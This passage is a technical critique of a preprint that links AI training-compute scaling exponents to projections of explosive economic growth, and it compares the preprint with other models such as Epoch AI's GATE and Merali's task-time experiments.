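| Confident | Factor of 3 | 92% | 0.070 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 63% | 0.10 |
| Speculative | Factor of 30 | 19% | 0.33 |

The preprint acknowledges this bias and suggests that more accurate figures for recent models may explain the higher frontier exponent. That is doubtful. It cites GPT-4 as a model with a reliable, disclosed figure, while Epoch AI gives GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 low-precision estimates. Mertens and colleagues relied on another public source for several large proprietary models and put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's figure. (Their main conclusions hold without the models from that source.)

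Some of the errors are systematic. Where Epoch AI has inferred compute from benchmark scores, regressing scores on compute is partly circular. This circularity pulls β towards the slope Epoch AI assumed and makes the fit look better than it is.

The preprint's compute figures also count only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They omit the reinforcement learning used to train the two DeepSeek-R1 models, in first and third place, and the computation those models use to work through problems at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason.

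### What the preprint's exponent means

The preprint calls its results "strong evidence that training compute causally affects model performance". Experiments have already shown that compute affects performance, but the growth model depends on the size of the effect, which this regression does not establish. Shared algorithmic progress probably makes the estimate of 0.064 too high, while distillation, random compute errors and harder tests for larger models probably make it too low. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

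The preprint's robustness checks do little to reduce the uncertainty about the exponent. Dropping the best or worst 5% of models keeps the full-sample estimate between 0.061 and 0.069, but all of these regressions use the same scores and compute figures, so they have the same biases.

The standard error of 0.021 measures only chance variation, and it is probably too small even for that, because the preprint treats every model as an independent observation. Models from one developer share data and methods, and DeepSeek and Alibaba made eight of the preprint's ten best-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues allow for this by grouping models by developer when they calculate standard errors.

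A forecast does not need a causal estimate if algorithms keep improving alongside compute as they did before, because an exponent that combines both effects will then predict performance correctly. This assumption is reasonable for a short forecast in which compute keeps growing at its recent rate. But the preprint projects much slower compute growth, and algorithmic progress may not slow in proportion. Adding algorithmic progress separately to a projection that uses a combined exponent would also count it twice.

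### Better designs

A cross-model regression can avoid some of these problems. Mertens and colleagues used 809 models and a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so that predictions cannot exceed 100%. They also included separate effects for developers and release periods. They found that ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The full regression explains 53% of the variation.

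The fitted slope depends on the sample. Among 122 models from major developers, it is 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. The preprint finds the opposite, with a higher exponent at the frontier. Overestimated compute for large proprietary models may contribute to the lower slope.

Comparing models from one family, such as the sizes of a single Llama generation, keeps algorithms and data roughly constant, but a family may have only three or four models. If the developer trains them all on the same amount of text, the smaller ones are more over-trained. If it distils the small models from the large ones, the comparison is no longer fair.

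The most reliable way to isolate the effect of compute is to train a ladder, a series of models from small to large that use the same method and data source and differ only in size and the settings that must change with it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained ladders of Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, and of LSTMs, an older design. A modern Transformer and one with several pre-2017-style components had nearly identical exponents, but LSTMs improved more slowly with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

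These ladders have precise compute figures and include any failed runs, but their largest models had under 30 million parameters. Applying such an exponent to frontier models requires extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. Ladders also usually measure loss, so forecasters still need to relate loss to research.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* tries to separate the effects of compute and algorithms in published data by estimating the scaling exponents and the rates of algorithmic progress together. It models the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data as growing exponentially over time. Separating the two effects is difficult because frontier compute also grew roughly exponentially, so the data contain few cases in which compute grew without algorithms improving, or the reverse.

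The LSTM result makes it even harder to separate the effects of compute and time. If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, fitting a model with a constant advantage across scales may count some of the effect of compute as an effect of time. Selection can also cause large errors. In Whitfill's simulations, true algorithmic progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unobserved algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these numbers depend on how much variation in algorithm quality he assumed.

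Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed compute but not algorithms. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify if the developer did not respond by improving its algorithms.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes an experiment that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of compute. It attributes 56% of the yearly reduction in task time to compute and 44% to algorithms. Random assignment makes the groups of professionals comparable, but the models still differed in their algorithms as well as their compute. This split therefore has the same weakness as other estimates from published models.

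### Published intervals can be too narrow

Good experimental data do not guarantee a realistic interval for the exponent. In the best-known example, the Chinchilla formula, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455.

Besiroglu and colleagues checked this interval with a bootstrap. They refitted the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from their reconstructed data. This gave a standard error of 0.018 and an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs.

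One of the original researchers later confirmed the cause. Their program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value made the fitting routine stop too early. This happened in each bootstrap repetition, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and appeared to agree almost perfectly. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each repetition from the values fitted to the full data.

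The correction changed the exponent as well as its interval. Reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of about 0.154 under the 2022 constants and 0.178 under the corrected fit. The two formulas are hard to tell apart within the range of the data, predicting total losses of 2.33 and 2.31 respectively at 10^21 FLOP. But the original formula predicts a loss of 1.91 at about 10^24 FLOP, and the corrected one doesn't reach that loss until about 10^25 FLOP.

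A curve with a higher floor and a steeper exponent can fit nearly as well as one with a lower floor and a flatter exponent. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four published training ladders, then searched for other curves that fitted each ladder's data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

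Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization does not always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all curves that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the lowest error any curve in each box could achieve. It discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others into smaller ones. The curves that remain form a band around the forecast. The band does not account for error from a wrong formula or unrepresentative data.

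The preprint's regression avoids this problem because a straight line through the logarithms has a single best fit, but the regression assumes that the line has no floor or ceiling. Forecasters who allow for either face the ambiguity.

Readers often cannot check how researchers handled such choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 describe how they fitted their curves and only 19 provide analysis code. Of the papers that state how many data points they fitted, most used fewer than 50 per curve. The survey also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

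## Working out how long-run growth depends on the exponent

The exponent's effect on growth depends on where the compute comes from. If compute follows a path the forecaster sets in advance, growth rises in proportion to the exponent. If companies buy compute with income from an economy that AI is enlarging, a small change in the exponent can determine whether growth stabilizes or keeps accelerating. Both results follow from the ideas equation.

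### Compute on a fixed path

Dividing the ideas equation, Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^φ, by the stock of ideas A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the growth rate itself changes over time:

ġ / g = λ × g_R − (1 − φ) × g

Here ġ is the change in g per year. Growing research effort raises the growth rate, and the growing stock of ideas lowers it because φ is below one. In a steady state the two effects cancel.

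Once AI does nearly all research, research effort R is close to η × M. Research efficiency η grows at β × g_C and AI capital M grows at g_M, so the steady state is

g = λ × (β × g_C + g_M) / (1 − φ)

The table shows the compute term, λ × β × g_C / (1 − φ), with λ and φ both set to 0.5. The exponent β and compute growth g_C appear only as a product, so a 20% error in either has the same effect. The rates are continuous, so fivefold compute growth each year means g_C = ln 5, or about 1.609.

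| Growth of compute | β = 0.06 | β = 0.08 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 9.7% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Twofold a year | 4.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 3% a year | 0.18% | 0.24% | 0.30% |

The same uncertainty about β changes projected growth by more than six percentage points in the first row and by about a tenth of a point in the last. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* assumes in its energy-limited case that compute and AI capital both grow by 3% a year, and it projects growth of 3.24%, of which the exponent contributes only 0.24 points.

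The first row could mislead, because an economy takes a long time to reach its steady state. Suppose ideas now grow by 1% a year, AI already does nearly all research, AI capital grows by 3% a year and β is 0.08. If compute grows fivefold a year, steady-state growth is 15.9% a year. But solving the equation for ġ gives growth of only 2.1% after 10 years and 5.2% after 25 years, by which time compute would have risen 3 × 10^17-fold. Putting today's compute growth into the steady-state formula therefore gives a rate that the economy would approach only if compute kept growing at this pace for many decades.

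Every entry in the table also depends on the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which equals one under the preprint's values. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) finds that US data fit a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, which makes the ratio one third. Growth rates give the same ratio if the tenfold rise in research effort since 1950, about 3% a year, produced steady productivity growth of about 1% a year. The preprint gets a ratio of one by matching 1% productivity growth to 1% population growth. But Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950, and that most of the rest came from more education, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research.

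With a ratio of one third, the compute term in the first row ranges from 3.2% to 5.4% instead of 9.7% to 16.1%. Correcting the ratio changes the projection more than moving β across its full range.

### Compute bought out of output

In the preprint's full model, companies spend a fixed share of output on AI, and output is proportional to the stock of ideas. Under steady growth, a stock built from a fixed share of output grows at the same rate as output, g. Compute and AI capital therefore both grow at g, and AI's research effort grows at (1 + β) × g.

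People still do part of the research. If the number of human researchers grows at n and AI supplies a share ψ of effective research effort, total effort grows at

g_R = (1 − ψ) × n + ψ × (1 + β) × g

Substituting this into the equation for ġ gives

ġ = λ × (1 − ψ) × n × g + [λ × ψ × (1 + β) − (1 − φ)] × g²

The bracket describes a feedback loop. A 1% larger stock of ideas raises output by 1%. Companies then have 1% more AI capital, and more compute makes each unit of it β% more efficient, so AI does (1 + β)% more research. Total research effort rises by ψ × (1 + β)%, and the flow of new ideas by λ times that. To keep the growth rate from falling, the flow has to make up for the drag of 1 − φ. If it more than makes up for it, the bracket is positive and growth feeds on itself. The share at which the bracket is zero is

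ψ* = (1 − φ) / (λ × (1 + β))

With λ and φ at 0.5, ψ* is 0.943 for β = 0.06, 0.926 for β = 0.08 and 0.909 for β = 0.10. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a related condition for an economy with several research sectors.

Below ψ*, with the AI share held fixed, growth settles at the rate where ġ is zero. The table gives this rate for different AI shares, assuming the number of human researchers grows 1% a year. The first two AI shares are the preprint's figures for today and 2050.

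| AI research share | β = 0.06 | β = 0.08 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.04% | 1.06% | 1.07% |
| 0.77 | 1.25% | 1.37% | 1.50% |
| 0.90 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.95 | No steady rate | No steady rate | No steady rate |

The exponent has little effect on projected long-run growth while people do much of the research. Near the threshold, even a small change in the exponent changes the projection greatly, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

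But an economy would move between rows of this table over time. The ratio of AI effort to human effort grows at (1 + β) × g − n, so the AI share approaches one whenever AI effort grows faster than the number of researchers. If growth stayed at 4.6%, the preprint's starting value, the share would rise from 0.41 to 0.926 in about 73 years. So ψ* is better understood as a point the economy passes as the AI share rises than as a line between two kinds of economy. In this model, whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether ψ* is below one.

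### When growth would become infinite

Well above the threshold, with ψ near one, the human term disappears and the equation reduces to

ġ = κ × g²

where κ (here a constant for the strength of the feedback) has to be positive for growth to accelerate. Dividing by g² shows that 1/g falls by κ every year. Starting from a growth rate g₀, it reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after

T = 1 / (κ × g₀) years

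Finding κ takes some care, because a stock built up from past output lags behind when output accelerates. The preprint's proofs appendix makes this correction for compute, which then grows at g − ġ/g instead of g. Putting that into the equation for ġ with ψ at one gives

κ = [λ × (1 + β) − (1 − φ)] / (1 + β × λ)

A few lines later, the appendix switches to a general formula that leaves out the denominator 1 + β × λ and divides by 1 − φ. The two formulas should agree when AI does all the research, but they do not. The mistake comes from the proof of the threshold, which divides both terms of the equation for ġ/g by 1 − φ. An earlier proof in the same appendix gives the correct equation. The extra division leaves ψ* unchanged because it cannot change the sign of the bracket, but with φ at 0.5 it makes the calculated growth accelerate about twice as fast.

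| β | ψ* | Years to infinite growth | Years by the preprint's general formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.943 | 746 | 362 |
| 0.08 | 0.926 | 565 | 272 |
| 0.10 | 0.909 | 457 | 217 |

All of these dates assume that growth starts at 4.6% and that AI does nearly all research from the first year.

The corrected dates still depend on an inconsistency. The appendix keeps AI capital proportional to current output, but AI capital builds up from past output, as compute does, so it should lag in the same way. If we give both stocks the same lag and ignore depreciation, the three dates become about 1,109, 837 and 674 years.

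The starting growth rate matters even more. The 4.6% figure is a calibration target meant to reflect AI-assisted research, while the preprint's calibration appendix puts actual productivity growth in 2024 at 1.1%. With a starting rate of 1.1%, the 565 years become about 2,360. The preprint's headline projection of 4.2% growth in 2050 is also lower than the simulation's starting rate of 4.6%.

Infinite output is physically impossible, as Trammell and Korinek point out in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They treat a path towards it as a benchmark that an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. Such a path is called "explosive" because of its mathematical form, but growth on it looks unremarkable for most of the period before the date when output would become infinite. With β at 0.08, growth rises from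 4.6% to 5.6% in the first hundred years.

### Small changes in λ and φ

The dates are so sensitive because κ depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. With β at 0.08, λ × (1 + β) is 0.54 and 1 − φ is 0.50, so the difference is 0.04. Raising φ from 0.50 to 0.52 increases the difference to 0.06 and brings the date forward from 565 to 377 years. Raising β from 0.08 to 0.12 has nearly the same effect, bringing it forward to 384 years.

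A change of 0.02 in φ has about the same effect as a 50% increase in the exponent. The preprint's own values of φ are inconsistent by that amount, with 0.50 in its worked example of energy-limited growth and 0.52 in its comparison with historical facts. At β = 0.08, lowering φ to 0.46 reduces the difference to zero, and growth then never becomes infinite.

The condition ψ* < 1 can also be written as

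(1 + β) × λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The exponent looks decisive because the preprint's ratio of exactly one puts the economy on the boundary, where any positive exponent leads to explosive growth. With other estimates of the ratio, which Trammell and Korinek collect, the exponent doesn't change the outcome.

| Evidence for the ratio | λ / (1 − φ) | ψ* at β = 0.08 | Exponent above which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
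| US economy | 1/3 | 2.78 | 2.0 |
| US economy, allowing for a decline in average researcher ability | 3/5 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Automation Thresholds preprint | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 0.19 | None; growth explodes even at zero |

A share cannot exceed one, so in the first two rows, no exponent proposed so far for research efficiency would produce an explosion. In the last row, the feedback from output to AI capital is enough by itself to produce one. That row describes a single industry, and would apply to the whole economy only if chips were the sole input to research and chip research had gained nothing from progress elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek also report a ratio above one for the efficiency of AI software.

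If the ratio is one third, the exponent has little effect on steady growth either. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would then raise long-run growth from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. If population growth is 1%, adding the compute exponent to their formula gives long-run growth of 0.55% for β = 0.06 and 0.58% for β = 0.10.

History may be a poor guide to the ratio once AI does the research. Companies can connect AI systems much more closely than people can connect their brains, which could raise λ. Companies can also run many copies of the best model, whereas a growing research profession has to recruit less talented people. But research may depend on information that only real economic activity produces, which even a very large number of AI researchers would have to wait for. Trammell and Korinek make all three arguments, but there isn't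 yet enough evidence to tell how much weight each deserves. Naudé reports simulations in which growth explodes only with very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters.

Even a precise estimate of the ratio would not determine the date. Setting λ = 1 and φ = 0 also gives a ratio of one and leaves ψ* unchanged, but it shortens the 565 years to 293. Trammell and Korinek note that the historical data help determine the ratio but cannot show whether λ and 1 − φ are both large or both small.

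### When people and AI are not interchangeable

These results rely on adding human and AI effort together. A more general formula lets them be imperfect substitutes:

R = [L_A^ρ + (η × M)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how easily one kind of effort replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is the simple sum. In general, the growth of research effort gives AI a weight of

s = (η × M)^ρ / [L_A^ρ + (η × M)^ρ]

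and growth accelerates once s, rather than ψ, passes the threshold of 0.926. With ρ at 0.5, this happens when AI effort makes up 99.4% of the simple sum of the two. The preprint's claim that imperfect substitution raises the threshold is therefore correct at these parameter values, although its proof is not.

If ρ is negative, neither people nor AI can fully replace the other in research. At ρ = −1, the weight s equals 1 − ψ, so AI's weight shrinks as AI becomes more plentiful. When AI supplies 92.6% of the simple sum, its weight is 7.4%. Research effort then grows little faster than the number of human researchers, and changing the exponent or the rate of compute growth has little effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same argument about tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If some steps in finding new ideas are essential and hard to improve, they can prevent explosive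 growth even as AI automates the others.

### The preprint's sensitivity results

In the calibration appendix's simulation, varying the exponent β from 0.01 to 0.15 shifts the "threshold crossing" by only 1.5 years. This threshold is M*, the critical size of AI capital, which the economy reaches after about 46 years. It is different from ψ*, and the result does not show that the timing of explosive growth is insensitive to the exponent.

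At the 300-year horizon, growth ranges from 6.5% to 15%. The blow-up formula gives a much wider range. Starting from 4.6% with AI doing nearly all research, growth after 300 years would be 4.9% for β = 0.01 and about 124% for β = 0.15, because infinite growth would by then be less than 12 years away.

One likely reason for the gap is that compute grows more slowly than output in the simulation. The compute index rises from 5.5 in year 80 to about 50 in year 200, or 1.8% a year. Productivity growth in year 80 is 5.8% in the preprint. If compute grew at that rate, as the theory implies, it would rise about a thousandfold over those 120 years instead of ninefold. The preprint does not explain the difference, so its 300-year figures are hard to connect to the equations in its proofs.

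The appendix also reports elasticities, the percentage change in growth for a 1% change in a parameter. For β, they are inconsistent:

| Horizon | Elasticity of growth with respect to β | Where the preprint gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | −0.03 | Both sensitivity tables |
| 80 years | +0.81 | Footnote to the first table |
| 80 years | +0.03 | Second table |
| 200 years | +0.81 | Main text |

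Raising β from 0.08 to 0.10 would lift growth from 5.8% to about 7.0% under the first 80-year figure, 0.81, but leave it at 5.8% under the second. The second is more plausible, because a 1% higher exponent raises research efficiency in year 80 by only about 0.14%, and with λ at 0.5 the immediate effect on growth is half of that. Later feedback could increase this effect, but would have to multiply it more than tenfold to reach 0.81. The footnote probably reports the 200-year result as an 80-year one.

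The preprint's scenarios vary the exponent β, baseline efficiency and M*, but the whole spread in their 2050 growth rates comes from the last two. Growth in 2050 is 3.3% in the conservative scenario, where β is 0.06, and 5.6% in the optimistic one, where β is 0.10. Based on the 25-year elasticity, raising β from 0.08 to 0.10 by itself would lower growth in 2050 by about 0.03 percentage points.

### Anchoring the exponent inside the data

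Stronger returns to compute should not reduce growth while compute is rising. The negative elasticity results from the preprint's choice of units. Its compute index C starts at 0.1, and raising a number below one to a higher power makes it smaller. Until C reaches one, a higher exponent β therefore lowers C^β, and AI's efficiency with it. At the start of the simulation, C^β is 0.87 for β = 0.06 and 0.79 for β = 0.10, so the "optimistic" exponent makes today's AI about 9% less efficient than the "conservative" one does, even though today's AI is the same in both cases.

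The index is still only 0.32 after 25 years. According to the preprint, it passes one around year 30, but if it grew at its average rate for years 25 to 80, it would not reach one until about year 47.

The solution is to choose an anchor, a compute level C_a at which performance stays fixed while the exponent varies:

η = η_a × (C / C_a)^β

Here η_a is efficiency at the anchor. Changing β now pivots the curve around a known point. The preprint also has an anchor, but it is accidental and lies at C = 1, decades into the future and far from any data. The next table compares that anchor with one at the start of the simulation. The entries are elasticities of research efficiency with respect to β, which equal β × ln(C / C_a).

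| Year | Compute index | Anchor at C = 1 | Anchor at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.32 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 80 | 5.5 | +0.14 | +0.32 |
| 200 | 50 | +0.31 | +0.50 |

With the anchor at the start, a higher exponent has no effect on today's AI and a growing positive effect afterwards.

The near-term results hardly depend on β because compute in the simulation only triples in the first 25 years, while training compute for frontier models recently tripled in less than nine months. The preprint instead attributes this insensitivity to compute that "remains below unity for several decades", and argues that this limits the role of extrapolation. But a forecaster could multiply the index by ten, so that it starts at one, without changing anything about the economy. With a realistic compute path and a proper anchor, the exponent would matter much sooner.

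A similar problem probably explains why the preprint finds that a higher λ lowers growth in 2050, with an elasticity of −0.40. The preprint attributes this to stronger diminishing returns, but a higher λ means weaker diminishing returns and raises growth in the steady-state formula. The starting values imply a total research effort R of about 0.17 in the model's units, and R is still below one after 25 years, so a higher λ makes R^λ smaller. Anyone who varies λ should adjust the constant δ so that today's flow of ideas stays the same.

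Changing β in the power law P = k × C^β while keeping k fixed causes much larger errors when compute is measured in FLOP, because only the prediction at a single FLOP stays the same. Raising β from 0.06 to 0.10 this way multiplies predicted performance at 10^25 FLOP by ten, even though researchers have already measured performance there.

The average of log compute in the sample is a natural anchor. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, and errors in its slope and in its height at that point are statistically independent under the usual assumptions. A recent model with well-measured performance is another reasonable choice, especially for a short forecast. The choice has a modest effect on the range of predictions. Exponents of 0.06 and 0.10 give predictions for 10^27 FLOP that differ by 20% with the anchor at 10^25 FLOP and by 32% with the anchor at 10^24 FLOP.

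Anchoring corrects the level of AI efficiency, which in turn corrects the AI share and the path to the steady state. It does not change the steady-state growth rate on a fixed compute path, because that rate depends on β × g_C regardless of units.

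## How other growth models use compute scaling

In the ideas equation, the scaling exponent sets how fast AI capital gets better at research. Other growth models use compute differently, so the same mistake about scaling affects their projections differently. It can change the date when AI can do all human work, or it can barely change growth because output depends mostly on work people still do.

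### Compute and the share of tasks AI can do

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and algorithms, to make people as well off as possible over time. More spending on AI buys more compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. This makes the economy larger, so it can afford more AI.

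The model counts effective compute, which is compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The factor starts at 1 in 2025. The share of all work tasks that AI can do, f, rises with effective compute C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_s) / (log T − log C_s)

T is the compute at which AI can do every task, and C_s is the compute at which it starts to do new ones. Below C_s, the share of tasks that machines can do stays at 10%, the default for the share they already do. Above T, it stays at 100%. Between C_s and T, each tenfold increase in compute raises the share by the same number of percentage points, and this slope plays the role of the scaling exponent.

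The default T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, nearly 11 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the model's starting date, 5 × 10^25. This figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution. No data on AI systems support it. Epoch AI lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. By default, C_s lies 55% of the way back from T to the starting run, measured in orders of magnitude. The table applies that rule to three values of T.

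| Compute for full automation (T) | AI starts on new tasks at | Extra tasks per tenfold compute | Share of tasks AI can do at 10^33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 22 points | 100% |
| 10^36.5 | 10^30.6 | 15 points | 47% |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 11 points | 14% |

With the same amount of compute, AI can do all human work in the first row and hardly more than today in the last. How far this uncertainty shifts the date of full automation depends on how fast effective compute grows. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and GATE assumes that algorithmic efficiency initially doubles each year. Together these multiply effective compute by ten every year, so a tenfold error in T moves full automation by about a year. If effective compute grew only tenfold per decade, the same error would move it by ten years.

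### Training compute and running compute

GATE also takes account of the compute that developers spend on running a model, called inference. A model with more inference compute can reason for longer or try several answers and pick the best. The formula is

C = C_T × i^(1/m)

where C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, i is the multiple by which inference compute increases, and m is 2 by default. Two extra orders of magnitude of inference therefore replace one order of magnitude of training. The default maximum for i is 10^5, which makes a model as capable as one trained with about 300 times more compute. Full automation then requires a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP instead of 10^36.5.

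For the hardest tasks, the AI equivalent of one worker takes at least 10^24 effective FLOP a year, or about 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed with 2025 algorithms. A model trained with only a tenth of the compute that the task calls for needs 100 times as much compute to run, or about 3,300 chips. AI may therefore be able to do a job long before it is cheap enough to replace workers.

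GATE's default values can already be compared with experience. GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute is nearly 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved at GATE's starting rate since the beginning of 2025, that is about 10^27.5 effective FLOP, and maximum inference raises it to about 10^30. That is still below the 10^30.6 at which AI starts on new tasks in the model. A forecaster who thinks AI has taken over some programming work since the beginning of 2025 should choose a lower T or an earlier starting point.

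### Ceilings and omissions in GATE

In GATE, hardware and algorithms get harder to improve as they approach a ceiling. The ceiling for hardware efficiency is 10^5 times its starting level. Once hardware has covered half that distance, in orders of magnitude, its efficiency grows half as fast as it otherwise would. For algorithms, the paper gives a ceiling of 10^4 times the starting level in one place and 10^5 in another. Usable compute also levels off towards 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because the Earth can shed only a limited amount of heat.

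These ceilings are well above what full automation requires. With algorithms 10^4 times as efficient, a run of 10^34 effective FLOP takes 10^30 actual FLOP. But the paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, and GATE does not model those delays. It also leaves out shortages of training data, an omission that its developers say could make its automation dates too early.

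Another limitation is that GATE measures compute on a single scale, so it doesn't distinguish algorithms that do existing tasks with less compute from those that make new tasks possible. Tasks also differ only in difficulty, so AI automates plumbing in the same way as accounting, without needing a robot. AI in GATE speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not in other fields, such as medicine and materials, an omission that may instead make projected growth too low.

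In the simulations in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announcement, the economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. The world also immediately invests 20% of its output in AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion result dubious in a later article about delays in building AI infrastructure, because nobody knows what such an investment would earn. Companies are more likely to expand in steps and check the returns before each one.

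The planner invests so much partly because it knows the value of T in advance. Epoch AI added an option in which the planner is unsure how far automation will go and learns as AI improves. The planner can then consider it possible that AI will stop improving at 60% of tasks, but the true curve in the simulation always reaches 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, investment can still exceed a fifth of world output under this uncertainty.

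Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as its own forecasts and describes the numbers as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. That seems right, because the model's dates depend on a value of T that nobody has measured. The model is still useful for seeing how investment, automation and growth affect one another.

### From office tasks to the whole economy

Merali measures how much time AI saves people today, which avoids the question of full automation. He reported gains for translators in 2024. For a larger experiment in 2025, he recruited over 500 professionals after screening out about 90% of applicants. Each participant received one of 13 AI models or none, at random, and completed tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

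Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, and 4.8% for tasks that also required other software, such as making slides or building a project schedule, though the latter was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants used a simple chat window with little access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what current AI agents can do on tasks that require other software.

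To get from these results to the US economy, Merali uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × gain per task × labour's share of costs

The share of tasks is 19.9% and labour's share is 57%. Merali calculates the gain per task by starting with the 81% and assuming that task times keep falling by 8% a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, an assisted worker is 2.75 times as productive as an unassisted one, a gain of 175%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 20% higher productivity over ten years.

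The forecast depends more on the yearly trend than on the compute exponent, so the statistical uncertainty about the compute effect, which could be zero, has limited influence on the result. Merali attributes 4.8 percentage points of the yearly reduction to compute and 3.5 to algorithms. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the forecast would fall from 20% to about 13%. With no further progress in either, it would be 9%.

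The extrapolation is still long. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period of the experiment, and another ten years at that rate would add nearly eight orders of magnitude. According to Merali, compute increased by about four orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and the best models of 2025.

A bigger problem is that the formula is accurate only for small changes. Its middle term should be the cost saving, which nearly equals the productivity gain when that gain is a few per cent. But when a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%, the labour cost of a task falls by only 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a productivity gain of about 7%. If spending on each kind of task stays a constant share of the total, the gain is about 12%. Correcting this step lowers the forecast more than removing the entire contribution of compute.

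Merali's forecast might still be too low, because it assumes that people keep doing the work with AI's help. In the experiment, the best models' work received grades above 6 when no person was involved and about 4.35 when one was. Companies that let AI finish such tasks alone could get better work and save more time. The forecast also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

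Why might large gains on some tasks do little for the economy? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, answer with a model in which every task is essential. Output Y depends on the amounts Y_i of the individual tasks:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of most tasks, because the scarcest tasks limit it. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks weak links.

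The table gives a simple example of how this affects the scaling exponent, with output shown as a multiple of its starting level. In this example, σ is 0.5, compute grows by ten orders of magnitude, machine productivity follows a power law in compute, and human productivity stays the same. Tasks have equal weight, and neither people nor machines switch between them.

| Share of tasks done by machines | β = 0.06 | β = 0.10 | Infinitely productive machines |
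|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 10 | No limit |

A higher exponent raises output more when AI has already taken over more tasks. The higher exponent makes machines 2.5 times as productive in every row, but this raises output by only 14% when people do half of the tasks, compared with 72% when they do a tenth.

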